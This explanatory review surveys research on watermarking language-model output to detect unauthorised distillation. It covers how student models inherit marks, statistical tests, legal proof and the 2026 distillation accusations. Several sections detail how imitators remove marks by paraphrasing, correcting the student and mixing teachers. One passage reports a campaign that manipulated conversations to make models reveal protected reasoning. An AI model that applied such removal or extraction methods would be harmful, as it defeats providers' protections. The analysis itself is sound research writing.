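The provider picks several features of an answer that have two equally good forms, such as single or double quotation marks in a program, and secretly favours one form of each. If the judge gives an answer at least 60 points out of 100, it then adds 5 points for the favoured form or subtracts 5 for the other. Two programs worth 80 points each might therefore receive 85 and 75. The student generates 16 answers to each question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely, so the student gradually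 adopts the favoured form.

Li and colleagues trained three open models, the largest of them Qwen3-30B-A3B, using scores from judges that included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each run with four features used 10,000 to 12,500 questions and 160,000 to 200,000 scored answers. For the largest student, the features were solution methods, such as coordinate geometry or a traditional geometric proof. Across nine student-judge pairs, students used the favoured forms 7.6 to 15.4 percentage points more often than students trained on ordinary scores. The mark barely changed how many problems they solved.

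To test a suspect model, the provider takes the number of correct answers with a favoured form, subtracts the number with the other form, and divides by the number of questions. It then ranks the result against those of 100 reference models. Half of these were trained on ordinary scores and half on scores that favoured unrelated features. All eight marked students tested scored higher than every reference, which gives p = 1/101. The lowest marked student scored 6.6 on a scale where the highest reference scored 1.5. None of 40 unmarked models from other families crossed the threshold. The full test used up to 500 questions per feature, but 400 in total were enough to separate the marked students from the references.

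The gap is convincing, though the eight students come from two experiments, each repeated four times. The reference models are a bigger problem in practice, because they had the same starting model, training questions and training method as the suspect, and a provider would rarely know these details about a rival. Training them also took 16 to 20 million scored answers for each experiment.

Using four features also limits how many providers can have their own pattern. A pattern that differs from the real one in a single feature would still get half the score on average, well above the threshold. Providers would therefore need patterns that differ in at least two features, and four features allow only eight such patterns. Honest customers who use the judge to grade work would also receive scores that depend slightly on quotation marks.

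### What later training does

After imitation training, a company usually trains the model further before selling it. This can make the mark hard to detect, even if the company isn't trying to remove it.

Further training on unmarked text can weaken or remove the mark, depending on the type of training. Gu and colleagues found that their students lost the mark within 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on ordinary web text. In the 2024 radioactivity experiment with 10% marked data, a second round of fine-tuning on human conversations left the mark detectable but raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in a test that used the suspect's weights. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned their students on 1,900 unmarked solutions to problems in code and science. With three-token contexts, the black-box test then caught 1% of the students at the 1% threshold, which is no better than chance.

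The open-weight test still caught 95% of these students when it used their original training solutions, but its detection rate fell by 41 to 87 percentage points on other questions. Chang and colleagues cite the 95% as evidence that the mark survives in the weights. As they concede in the appendix, however, that result shows only that the students still remembered the solutions.

Reinforcement learning did far less damage. After further training on maths, logic puzzles or following instructions, the black-box test still caught at least 93% of students at the 1% threshold. But these were short runs on groups of 10 to 20 students, and they moved the weights less than a tenth as far as the extra fine-tuning did. A commercial developer may use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, and these results can't show whether the mark would survive that.

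The preferences in *Radioactive Feedback* lasted better. After 1,024 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, the largest student's preference for the favoured methods fell only from 15.4 to 15.2 percentage points. Such conversations do little to train a model to solve geometry problems differently.

### How close this comes to a commercial rival

The next table compares the evidence that each approach needed.

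| Source | Marked training data | Access to the suspect | Amount tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 640,000 passages, all marked | Answers | 200 tokens at a time | Median p = 8 × 10⁻⁷ with a one-token context |
| *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* | About 10,000 of 100,000 pairs | Answers | About 15,000 short answers | p < 10⁻⁵ |
| Sander and colleagues | 2,352 solutions, all marked | Weights and training data | 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions | p = 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ |
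| Chang and colleagues | 1,900 solutions, all marked | Answers | 1,900 long answers | 45% to 79% caught at the 0.1% threshold |
| Li and colleagues | 160,000 to 200,000 scored answers | Answers | 400 to 2,000 answers | 8 of 8 caught at the 1% threshold |

The 2024 result and the one from Chang and colleagues seem to conflict on whether a student model can be detected when 10% of its training data is marked. But 10% meant about 10,000 answers in the 2024 experiment and 190 solutions in the later one. The 2024 experiment also used a stronger bias and trained all of the student's weights. If a rival collected millions of marked answers, its model might therefore show the mark even if those answers were a small part of its training data, although nobody has tested this at that scale.

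These experiments are realistic in some ways. Chang and colleagues used students from several model families, tested them without access to the imitator's questions, and kept only correct solutions for training, as a sensible imitator would. But they knew that the students had copied maths. When they tested the same students on programming questions with three-token contexts, they caught 4% at the 1% threshold, and 1% on general conversation. A provider that guesses the wrong subject would probably find nothing.

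The experiments with diluted data mixed marked and unmarked answers from the same teacher. None combined answers from several providers, each with its own key, so this is another gap in the evidence. If three providers contributed equally, each one's share would be a third, between the 10% at which the test of Chang and colleagues failed and the 75% at which it worked well.

Some commercial services also hide the model's full reasoning. Chang and colleagues cite research in which imitators expanded short answers and summaries into new reasoning that was nearly as useful for training as the original. If another model writes that reasoning, most of the tokens the student learns from never carried the provider's mark.

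Context length may matter most for the marks now in use. Google's published SynthID-Text hashes the last four tokens, one more than the longest context that Chang and colleagues tried. If Claude's version does the same, its mark is the kind that student models learn most slowly, and detecting it in a student would take either much more marked training data or a more sensitive test.

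## Whether an imitator can remove the mark

In most of the experiments so far, student models trained on the provider's answers unaltered. An imitator who expects a mark can try to remove it before training. Counting words exposed the synonyms that earlier text marks substituted, and renaming variables erased many earlier marks in code. Token-level marks have no fixed list of odd words to find, because the favoured tokens change with the context.

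Whether an imitator can remove the mark depends on what they know about it. An unaware imitator can only weaken the mark by accident, for instance by collecting answers at a low temperature. An informed imitator knows that there is a mark, and perhaps how that type of mark works, but doesn't have the key. Anyone who copies Claude is now an informed imitator, since Anthropic has announced that it uses a version of SynthID-Text.

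### Rewriting the answers or correcting the student

*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an informed imitator can train a student that gains its teacher's abilities without inheriting the watermark. The teacher, the open model GLM-4-9B-Chat, produced 200,000 questions and answers under each of six marks. Three were green lists and three were versions of SynthID-Text, with zero, one or two preceding tokens in the hash. The students were Llama 7B and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

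The researchers compared three kinds of removal:

- **Ordinary rewriting:** a paraphrasing model called DIPPER rewords every answer before the student trains on it.
- **Targeted rewriting:** the paraphraser also steers away from word choices that the imitator suspects the key favours.
- **Correction afterwards:** the student trains on the original answers, and the imitator offsets the suspected preferences whenever the student writes.

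The table gives the median p-values for Llama 7B.

| Mark and preceding tokens in the hash | Tokens tested | No removal | Ordinary rewriting | Targeted rewriting | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, 0 | 3,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Green list, 1 | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.012 |
| Green list, 2 | 1 million | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, 0 | 3,000 | 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
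| SynthID-Text, 1 | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 | 0.45 | 0.044 |
| SynthID-Text, 2 | 1 million | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.985 |

Ordinary rewriting failed to remove the mark when it used either of the two green lists that student models learn most easily. The other two methods raised every p-value above 0.01, and Pan and colleagues conclude that both remove the mark thoroughly.

In the last row, the student hadn't learned the mark well enough for the test to find it, so there was nothing to remove. However, Pan and colleagues only counted marked tokens, and the newer test by Chang and colleagues detects the mark in many SynthID-Text students where counting doesn't.

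### How much of the mark is left

The claim that correction afterwards removes the mark "thoroughly" is too strong. For the green list with a one-token context, the p-value fell from 0.099 after 10,000 tokens to 0.034 after 20,000 and 0.012 after 30,000. A weak remaining bias would produce this pattern, because the gap from chance, in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of tokens. That gap is about an eighth of what it was without correction, so a provider would need about 70 times as much text for the same evidence.

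If the trend continued, 100,000 tokens would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 300,000 would give one below 10⁻¹². The researchers tested a million tokens for other marks, so that amount of text is realistic. The p-value for an unmarked model also fell, from 0.48 to 0.36, so the key may account for a small part of the trend. With targeted rewriting, the p-value shows no such decline.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified attacks to large language model watermarks*, tried the correction method on another Llama-3.2-1B student, and it worked much less well. For a green list with a one-token context, the median p-value rose only from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ in passages of at most 512 tokens. Their student had trained on 32,000 answers instead of 200,000, which may have been too few for the correction to work well. They were also proposing a rival method and may not have tuned this one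 carefully.

The two papers also report conflicting results for ordinary rewriting. With a fixed green list, the p-value after rewriting with DIPPER was 0.007 for 1,000 tokens in the first paper and 10⁻¹³ for about half as many in the second. The outcome evidently depends on the details of the mark and the training, so results from a single pair of models are a poor guide to others.

Yi and colleagues' own method trains a fresh student on text in which they have weakened the mark. It raised the p-value for the one-token green list to 0.25. They say it preserves the student's general performance, but their students had improved so little from imitation that a small loss could cancel most of the gain. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, imitation raised one student's score from 37.7% to 45.3% without the removal method, but only to 38.4% with it. In some other settings the loss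 was negligible.

### Why wording is an exposed place for a mark

A token-level mark depends on exact sequences of words. If a paraphraser changes "cold and grey" to "grey and chilly", the marked choice disappears and the new words have no connection with the key, but the statement about the weather stays the same. An imitator mostly wants facts, methods and steps of reasoning, which can be worded in many ways.

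Correcting the student after training is possible because the mark depends only on the last few tokens, while a sensible continuation depends on the whole passage. Pan and colleagues took 1,000 passages that ended in "the" and looked at how training had changed the student's next-word predictions. The changes from learning the subject varied widely between passages, but those from the mark were much the same every time, so the researchers could offset the mark with little effect on what else the student had learned.

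Long contexts make the mark harder to remove, because the imitator sees fewer examples of each context. But for the same reason, the student model also learns less of the mark.

### What removal costs

With rewriting, the students lost much of what they had learned. The following table shows Llama 7B's scores, averaged over the six marks. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, and MT-Bench scores written answers out of 10.

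| Test | Before imitation | No removal | Ordinary rewriting | Targeted rewriting | Correction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 41.8% | 45.1% | 42.6% | 41.0% | 45.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 34.1% | 41.5% | 40.1% | 39.4% | 43.4% |
| MT-Bench | 2.64 | 4.10 | 3.16 | 2.71 | 4.02 |

On MT-Bench, the student kept about a third of its improvement after ordinary rewriting and only 5% after targeted rewriting, the one method that left no visible trace of the mark. With correction afterwards, it kept 94% of its improvement, but a faint mark remained.

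That trade-off may be largely due to the paraphraser. DIPPER dates from 2023, and its writing was weak even for that time. When Chang and colleagues rewrote marked maths solutions at three strengths, none lowered the accuracy of the student models. Mild rewriting left the mark detectable, but stronger rewriting mostly hid it. This result is probably more relevant to an imitator today, and it is bad news for the provider.

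These methods need only modest computing time. On eight graphics processors, ordinary rewriting of the 200,000 answers took 31.8 hours and targeted rewriting took 37.1. Preparing the correction took only 3.6 hours, but the correction then slowed every answer by 0.0068 seconds per token, or 3.4 seconds for a 500-token answer. It also works only while the imitator controls how the student generates text. The student's weights still contain the mark, so if the imitator publishes them, the provider can test them directly.

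An imitator needs to know little about the mark to remove it. Pan and colleagues' methods require the collected answers and the student model from before and after training, all of which an imitator has. They don't require the key, access to the provider's detector or the exact design of the mark, but they do assume that the mark depends on a few preceding tokens, as most published marks do.

### Answers from several teachers

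An imitator may also weaken a mark without trying, by training on answers from more than one provider. Pan and colleagues mixed 100,000 answers marked with one green-list key with 100,000 marked with its opposite. Each mark alone had given a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸. For a student trained on the mixture, the p-values were 0.28 and 0.72, because each key favoured the tokens that the other discouraged.

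Real providers are unlikely to choose opposite keys. A more realistic mixture combined a green list with SynthID-Text. The green list's p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and SynthID-Text's from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Both marks were still detectable, and a provider could have strengthened the evidence by asking for more text. As the number of randomly chosen green-list keys increased, with the total number of answers held constant, detection became steadily harder but the student's MT-Bench score barely changed. The study used only one teacher model, so it doesn't show how answers from different models would combine.

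### A planted line in the reasoning

One defense against these attacks is to put the mark where rewording doesn't affect it. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) have a second model rewrite the teacher's worked reasoning before the customer sees it. This model adds an arbitrary statement, such as "x137 = 666", to 10% of the solutions, while keeping the logical steps and the final answer. A student model trained on the solutions learns to complete "x137 =" with "666", and the provider tests for that.

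The mark can be detected with few queries because it is more like a planted wrong answer than a statistical bias. The researchers ran 100 trials for each student model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With five test prompts, they detected the mark in 100% of trials for Llama-3.1-8B, 98% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 55% for Llama-3.2-3B. With 20 prompts, the detection rates were 99% or 100%, and the false alarm rate never exceeded 2%.

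In the same comparison, the test for the 2021 synonym mark gave false alarms in 76% to 80% of trials with five prompts and in 99% to 100% of trials with 20. This is expected when a binomial test assumes the wrong rate.

Ma and colleagues then tried to remove their own mark. The table shows how the students' GSM8K accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with training on unmarked solutions.

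| Treatment of the marked solutions | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.2 | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| Delete the text around every equals sign | −52.6 | −44.3 | −56.5 |
| Reword with a paraphraser called Parrot | −36.6 | −26.7 | −31.5 |
| Apply Yi and colleagues' method | −22.0 | −31.6 | −22.0 |

The mark remained detectable after all three treatments, and rewording made it easier to detect. Yi and colleagues' method looks for shifts in everyday word choice, which this mark doesn't cause because it appears only after its trigger. From these results, Ma and colleagues conclude that any treatment strong enough to hide the mark also destroys the reasoning the imitator wanted.

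This seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, whose students lost the evidence of a mark and kept their abilities, but the two imitators had different knowledge and tools. Pan and colleagues' imitator expected a bias in word choice and used a method designed to counter it, while Ma and colleagues' imitator didn't know the text of the mark and used blunt or unsuitable tools. For example, deleting the text around every equals sign in a maths solution also deletes the maths. Parrot is also a weak choice because, as *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) points out, it works sentence by sentence, while DIPPER can reword and reorder whole paragraphs.

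An informed imitator would have a much easier task. The same meaningless statement appears in a tenth of the solutions, so word counts would reveal it, and the imitator could delete that line without affecting the reasoning. Ma and colleagues exclude this case by assumption because the provider can choose any text and uses it rarely. The irrelevant mention of x137 might also confuse a student or engineer who pays for a worked solution.

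The same paper also uses rewriting to make the reasoning useless as training material. Training on solutions reworded in dense, technical language lowered one student model's GSM8K accuracy from 74.9% to 13.6%. Training on final answers alone resulted in even lower accuracy, 6.1%, so an imitator can't avoid the problem by discarding the reasoning.

The imitator's knowledge matters here too. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling, another method that makes answers less useful for training. The method was much less effective against an imitator who gave more weight to the most instructive answers than against one who weighted all answers equally.

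### Follow-up questions as a mark

*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversational habit as the mark. The provider gives the teacher a hidden instruction to end its answers with a question about the user's situation or purpose. A student trained on those answers should learn the habit, and the provider can check for it with ordinary queries.

The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, included such a question in 91% of its answers. The researchers trained small student models from three families on about 3,000 answers each and had another model judge the students' replies to 561 new prompts.

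| Student | Trained on unmarked answers | Question in about 18% of the teacher's answers | Question in 91% of the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.0% | 15.5% | 80.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.7% | 32.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1.7% | 16.0% | 41.1% |

In another version, the habit was giving advice tied to the user's goal instead of asking a question, in phrases such as "In practice, this works best when". A fifth of the training examples called for this advice. Students also picked up the habit, but showed it in only 7% to 12% of their answers. In a study with 20 people, marked and unmarked conversations received similar ratings, although a group that small could easily miss a mild annoyance.

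Yang and colleagues describe the mark as partly robust to paraphrasing, but they paraphrased the users' prompts, not the teacher's answers. This lowered the rate at which the teacher showed the mark from 91% to 60%, and students trained on the new answers showed it roughly 43% to 74% as often as before. The imitator in these tests doesn't know about the mark, but a question at the end of nearly every answer is easy to notice and remove. The researchers say the most pressing cases still to test are rewritten answers and attacks by imitators who know about the mark.

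The habit is also weaker evidence about a commercial chatbot than about these students, because many chatbots end their answers with an offer or a question. The researchers used base models, which have had no training as assistants, because an assistant may already have the habit. A provider would have to show that a suspect model ends answers this way far more often than other assistants do, which again raises the problem of finding suitable reference models.

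### Marks in grammar and rare words

Liu, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, looked for marks that would survive better than a green list. They first measured how much of a green list a student model inherits. Students trained on news texts with a z-score of at least 20 wrote texts that averaged between 4.7 and 7.3, above the usual threshold of 4. Students trained on short summaries of conversations averaged between −0.5 and 2.0, too low to detect the mark.

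They then had the teacher write either entirely in the present continuous tense or entirely in the passive voice. In all 24 combinations of mark, teacher, student and dataset, every student text they tested followed the rule. Students trained on real data followed it in 4% to 26% of texts, depending on the rule and the model.

The researchers expect readers to miss such marks because they attend to words more than to grammar. That is hard to believe when every sentence from a news service is passive, and the researchers didn't ask any readers. An informed imitator could spot the rule without a key and restore normal grammar with any competent language model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the imitator doesn't inspect the data.

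They also tested whether changes to the finished student would remove the mark. Further fine-tuning on real data removed the marks but sometimes made the output less fluent. Pruning, which deletes less important weights, often left the mark in over 80% of outputs, and storing the weights less precisely to save memory had little effect on it. Chang and colleagues also found that their token-level mark remained detectable after both kinds of compression. An imitator who compresses a student to make it cheaper to run is therefore unlikely to remove the mark by accident.

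*LexiMark* (2025) reports that a word-substitution mark stayed detectable after further training on a different dataset. In one test, a small model was trained on marked books and then on a company's emails. But this mark helps a dataset's owner check whether a model trained on particular texts. It makes those texts easier to recognise and doesn't need to appear in the model's output, so a provider can infer little from its durability about a mark that must appear in a student model's answers.

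### When a stronger mark is easier to filter out

If a provider responds to removal by making the mark stronger, this can backfire. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (Huang, Shao and Baluta, 2025) reports one such case. In federated learning, several parties train one model without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own text and sends the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them.

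Huang and colleagues simulated 30 parties training a shared model, and two of the parties used text with a green-list mark. When the server simply averaged the parties' changes, the mark was detectable in the largest model, with p-values of 2 × 10⁻⁸ on web text and 5 × 10⁻²⁴ on instructions and answers. When the server discarded unusual changes before averaging, the p-values rose to 0.61 and 0.28, so the mark was no longer detectable. The model's prediction error increased by at most 0.34%. The server was given the share of parties that used marked text, but not the key.

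The next table shows the results as the green-list bias, δ, increased. All 30 parties used machine-generated text here, so that the server couldn't simply separate it from human writing.

| Bias δ | p-value with simple averaging | Marked parties' changes that passed the filter | p-value with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 60.2% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 21.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1.0% | 0.27 |
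| 5 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.7% | 0.79 |

A model learns a mark because the mark pushes its weights consistently in one direction, but the same push reveals which parties are marked. With a weaker bias, more of their changes get through, but the model has less to learn from.

The conflict is less direct in imitation training. The server can discard the marked contributions because 28 other parties supply enough to train the model. An imitator already knows which answers came from the provider and could leave them all out, but it wants to train on them.

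## What a positive test proves and whether it deters extraction

Suppose an imitator leaves the mark in place and the provider's test gives a p-value of one in a billion. To show that the developer did something wrong, the provider has to establish four things:

1. The suspect model carries the mark.
2. The marked text came from the provider's model.
3. The developer collected that text from the provider's service and didn't just pick it up from public writing.
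4. Collecting it broke a contract or a law.

The p-value is evidence only about whether the mark is there. Suppose a judge is 99.9% sure that it is. Given that, the judge is 95% sure that the mark came from the provider's model. If it did, the judge is 60% sure that the developer collected the answers directly, and if so, 90% sure that doing so was unlawful. Multiplying these figures gives a 51% chance that the whole accusation is right. If further testing removes all doubt about the mark, the result is still 51%. The threshold of 10⁻⁶ that He and colleagues recommended to judges protects a developer against a chance match, but not against a mistake about where its data came from.

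### Where the marked text came from

Each provider has its own key, so a test with Anthropic's key shouldn't flag text from another company's marked model. *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the key can show only how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text. A provider testing a student model has to infer even more, because the student wrote the tested text and Claude wrote at most some of the student's training data.

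*DITTO* (An, Park et al., 2025) also showed that an outsider can forge a provider's mark without the key. A mark alone therefore doesn't prove where the text came from, and an accused developer could say that someone planted forged text in its training data.

That defence is more plausible for a single document than for a whole model. A forger can put a false mark on one article in seconds, but would have to get a lot of forged text into a training set to leave a trace in a student model. In the experiments by Chang and colleagues, their black-box test did not detect 190 marked solutions among 1,900. A developer with good records could also point to the files that contained the forged text.

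The accused developer may also suspect that the provider tried many keys and reported only the one that gave the strongest result. The provider can answer this suspicion if it deposited the key with a third party before the developer trained its model.

The mark may also have passed through another company's model. If one developer trains a model on Claude's answers and a second developer trains another on that model's answers, the second model may inherit a faint version of the mark even if its developer never used Claude.

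### Marked text on the public web

Google's researchers had to deal with innocent exposure in 2011, when they found their own translations among the web pages they were collecting. Developers now face the same problem on a larger scale. Customers post marked answers in articles, forums and code repositories, and other developers collect those pages as training data.

If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens of web text and 0.1% of those tokens came from a marked model, the training set contains 10 billion marked tokens. That is comparable to the "billions of tokens" that US agencies accuse six Chinese developers of extracting.

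For now, dilution should help separate the two cases, because an imitator's fine-tuning set may consist mostly of marked answers, while web text contains few of them. The table below shows the effect for a green list with δ = 2 when every choice is between two equally likely words. It assumes that the student learns the average preference in its training data exactly, which real students only approximate.

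| Share of training text with the mark | Student's expected share of green words | Choices needed for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 110 |
| 10% | 51.9% | about 11,000 |
| 1% | 50.19% | about 1.1 million |
| 0.1% | 50.019% | about 110 million |

When the marked share of the training data falls by a factor of ten, the provider needs a hundred times as much text to detect the mark. At a share of 0.1%, few tests would collect enough. But if marked text grows to 10% of the web, a model whose developer never queried the provider could test positive in a test of ordinary size. The provider might then be unable to tell that developer from an imitator that diluted its marked answers with other text.

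The usual safeguards against false positives don't protect a developer whose model picked up the watermark from web pages. No text on the web carries the decoy keys, so the real key would still rank first if the model had trained on enough marked pages. Reference models from before the watermark don't help either, because they had no exposure to it. The provider needs recent reference models whose developers certainly didn't copy its model, and these may be hard to find.

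Shared datasets make direct collection harder to prove, because anyone who receives one can train on it without contacting the developer of the model that produced it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. The translations would also have lost any mark in o1's choice of tokens, since GPT-4o mini chose the new words.

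The subject of the marked text may help show how a model came to be trained on it. If the mark is strong on one narrow kind of task and absent elsewhere, and the provider's records show that someone requested thousands of such answers, the model is unlikely to have picked up the mark from general web text. Chang and colleagues' test rarely detected their student models trained on maths when it used questions about other subjects. This makes an unknown student model hard to find, but it could help a provider show what a known one had copied.

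### Separate keys for periods and customers

A provider could change its watermark key every month. If a model's developer picked up watermarked text only from the web, the model should show traces of each key roughly in proportion to the amount of text online marked with that key, and older text has had longer to spread. A strong trace of last month's key and almost none of the earlier ones would suggest that the developer recently collected text directly from the provider's model.

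Imitators seem to follow new releases closely. Anthropic reports that a campaign it attributes to the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Monthly keys would barely reduce customers' privacy, since they reveal only roughly when Claude wrote a text. But each key would mark a smaller part of an imitator's data, and the provider would have to correct its p-values for testing several keys.

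A separate key for each customer could identify the account that collected the answers, but it would probably fail against a large campaign. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of holding 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account held an average of 667 exchanges, so each customer key would have marked about 0.004% of the total on average. Unless the provider also used a common key for some of the choices, it would have replaced one mark that might be detectable with 24,000 that almost certainly weren't.

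Customer keys would also make customers traceable, because whoever holds the keys could link an anonymous article to the account that produced it. A whistle-blower who used Claude to tidy up a complaint would be at risk, as would anyone whose government could order the provider to run the test. An and colleagues mention several existing designs that can carry customer identifiers. Anthropic's current mark does not carry them.

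A provider could instead reserve one extra key for accounts it already suspects of working together. Because the whole group would share that key, its answers would add up to a single strong mark. Finding the mark in a student would link the student to that group and not merely to Claude. The method has a downside for bystanders, because the proxy services that resell access to Claude mix imitators' queries with those of unrelated customers. A proxy operator could also sell the same answers to several developers.

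### What contracts and laws forbid

Even proof that a developer collected the output directly doesn't settle whether it broke the law. The Reuters review describes distillation as legal and common in many countries. However, OpenAI's terms limit the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission for distillation.

A breach of these terms is the simplest claim a provider could make. But a contract generally binds only those who agreed to it, so the claim is strongest against the account holder. A developer that bought answers from a reseller or downloaded them in a public dataset may never have accepted the terms. The provider then needs some other legal basis, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, finds that most branches of US intellectual property law fit badly:

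- **Copyright** could cover a model's software, but a student doesn't copy the software. US law doesn't treat an AI system as an author, and it protects AI-generated text only if a person contributed enough to it.
- **Patents** cover particular inventions, and training on a model's answers doesn't by itself use a patented method.
- **Trade secrets** must be secret, while anyone with an account can read ordinary answers. A US appeals court did let a claim over the mass copying of online insurance quotes go ahead, in *Compulife v. Newman*. That case also involved a private database and allegedly copied program code.

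Sokhansanj makes an exception for hidden material such as a model's full private reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of imitators obtaining it. That claim needs revising because in September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign, begun by early July, to extract its models' protected reasoning. The operators manipulated conversations to make the models reproduce the reasoning, rather than breaking into a database. A company has a better case for claiming secrecy over reasoning that it hides and defends than over ordinary answers.

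Sokhansanj considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, more promising. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, merely breaking a website's terms usually doesn't violate this law, but getting around a block might. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. A developer that opens accounts under false names after a provider has banned it could be in a similar position.

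The strongest legal argument concerns how the developer got access, which a watermark in a student model can't show. Account records can show this, but not whether the developer trained on the answers it collected. A provider with both kinds of evidence could connect a group of false accounts to a finished product. Sokhansanj's review of the law discusses no case in which a watermark decided the outcome. It mentions a recent suit in which the plaintiff alleged that tricking a model past its restrictions was theft of trade secrets, but the parties settled before the court considered the merits.

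### Explaining the evidence to a court

He et al. argued in 2021 that a judge could understand a list of replaced words more easily than the evidence from the 2011 method, which is a surplus of ones in a string of hashed bits. They have a point, because a judge can read the suspect model's answers, see "outstanding" where most writers would put "great", and compare them with another model's answers. The defence can make the same comparison without a cryptographer's help.

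A list of watermarked words that is easy to understand is also easy to misread. Forty examples of "outstanding" are evidence of copying only if other models use the word less often. The test by He and colleagues assumed the wrong rate, and in most of the trials by Ma and colleagues it flagged models that had not been trained on the watermarked text. A judge would not find such a mistake easier to spot just because the word is familiar. Showing the list in open court would also reveal to imitators which words to change back.

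Courts already accept evidence that jurors can't calculate for themselves, such as the probability of a chance match between DNA samples. An expert could use decoy keys to explain a keyed mark just as plainly, by saying that the company used one key, that 999 others drawn the same way were never used, and that the suspect model's answers fit the real key best. The court wouldn't need to understand the hash function, but it would still need to hear about innocent exposure.

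### The accusations of 2026

In the public disputes so far, the accusers have relied mainly on account records. Anthropic said in February that it had identified DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax from internet addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It couldn't have used Claude's watermark, which it introduced six months later. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the queries with the company's public product plans, but this is only indirect evidence that the answers were used to train a model.

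The US government followed on 8 September with a joint cybersecurity advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. In it, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies say the Chinese government probably knew, and they call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development.

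The advisory names the models each company copied. It says that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions of V3, so the agencies may have given the wrong end date. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and use under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would probably not break a contract.

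Outsiders can't easily resolve such questions because the agencies haven't published the raw access logs behind their findings, as 三村 (2026) points out in *米政府、中国AI企業6社の「産業規模の蒸留」を名指し DeepSeek・Moonshot・Alibabaなど*, on a Japanese security site. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. Chen and Li overstate the matter when they complain, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, that the advisory gave no evidence. The advisory identifies companies, models and methods, but readers do have to take the agencies' word for the attribution.

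A watermark could help here because anyone with the key can repeat the test on a public model, whereas account logs are confidential and come from the accuser. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024 or earlier, and according to the advisory, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all used Gemini 2.5 Pro or a preview of it. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish the weights of many of their models, which allows a more sensitive test. If the collected answers carried the watermark, Google could give an independent laboratory its key to test these models. However, the published version of Google's watermark depends on the four preceding tokens, so even a model trained on Gemini's output might show no trace of it.

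### When copying stops paying

A watermark deters an imitator only if the penalty it expects is larger than the gain from copying. Let G be the gain and L the penalty. Let a be the chance that the provider can test the student at all, d the chance that the test then detects the mark, and s the chance that a positive result leads to the penalty. An imitator that cares only about money will copy if:

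G > a × d × s × L

Suppose copying saves a company $50 million, with a = 0.9, d = 0.6 and s = 0.1. The chance of a penalty is 5.4%, so the penalty has to exceed about $926 million to deter copying. With a perfect test (d = 1), it still has to exceed about $556 million. If the provider kept the original test but had a 50% chance of enforcing the penalty (s = 0.5), the threshold would fall to about $185 million. In this example, better enforcement lowers the required penalty much more than a better watermark does.

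Removing the watermark weakens deterrence. Suppose the penalty is $1 billion, enough to make copying unprofitable under the original assumptions. If the imitator spends $1 million rewriting the answers and this lowers d from 0.6 to 0.1, its expected penalty falls from $54 million to $9 million, and copying is profitable again by about $40 million.

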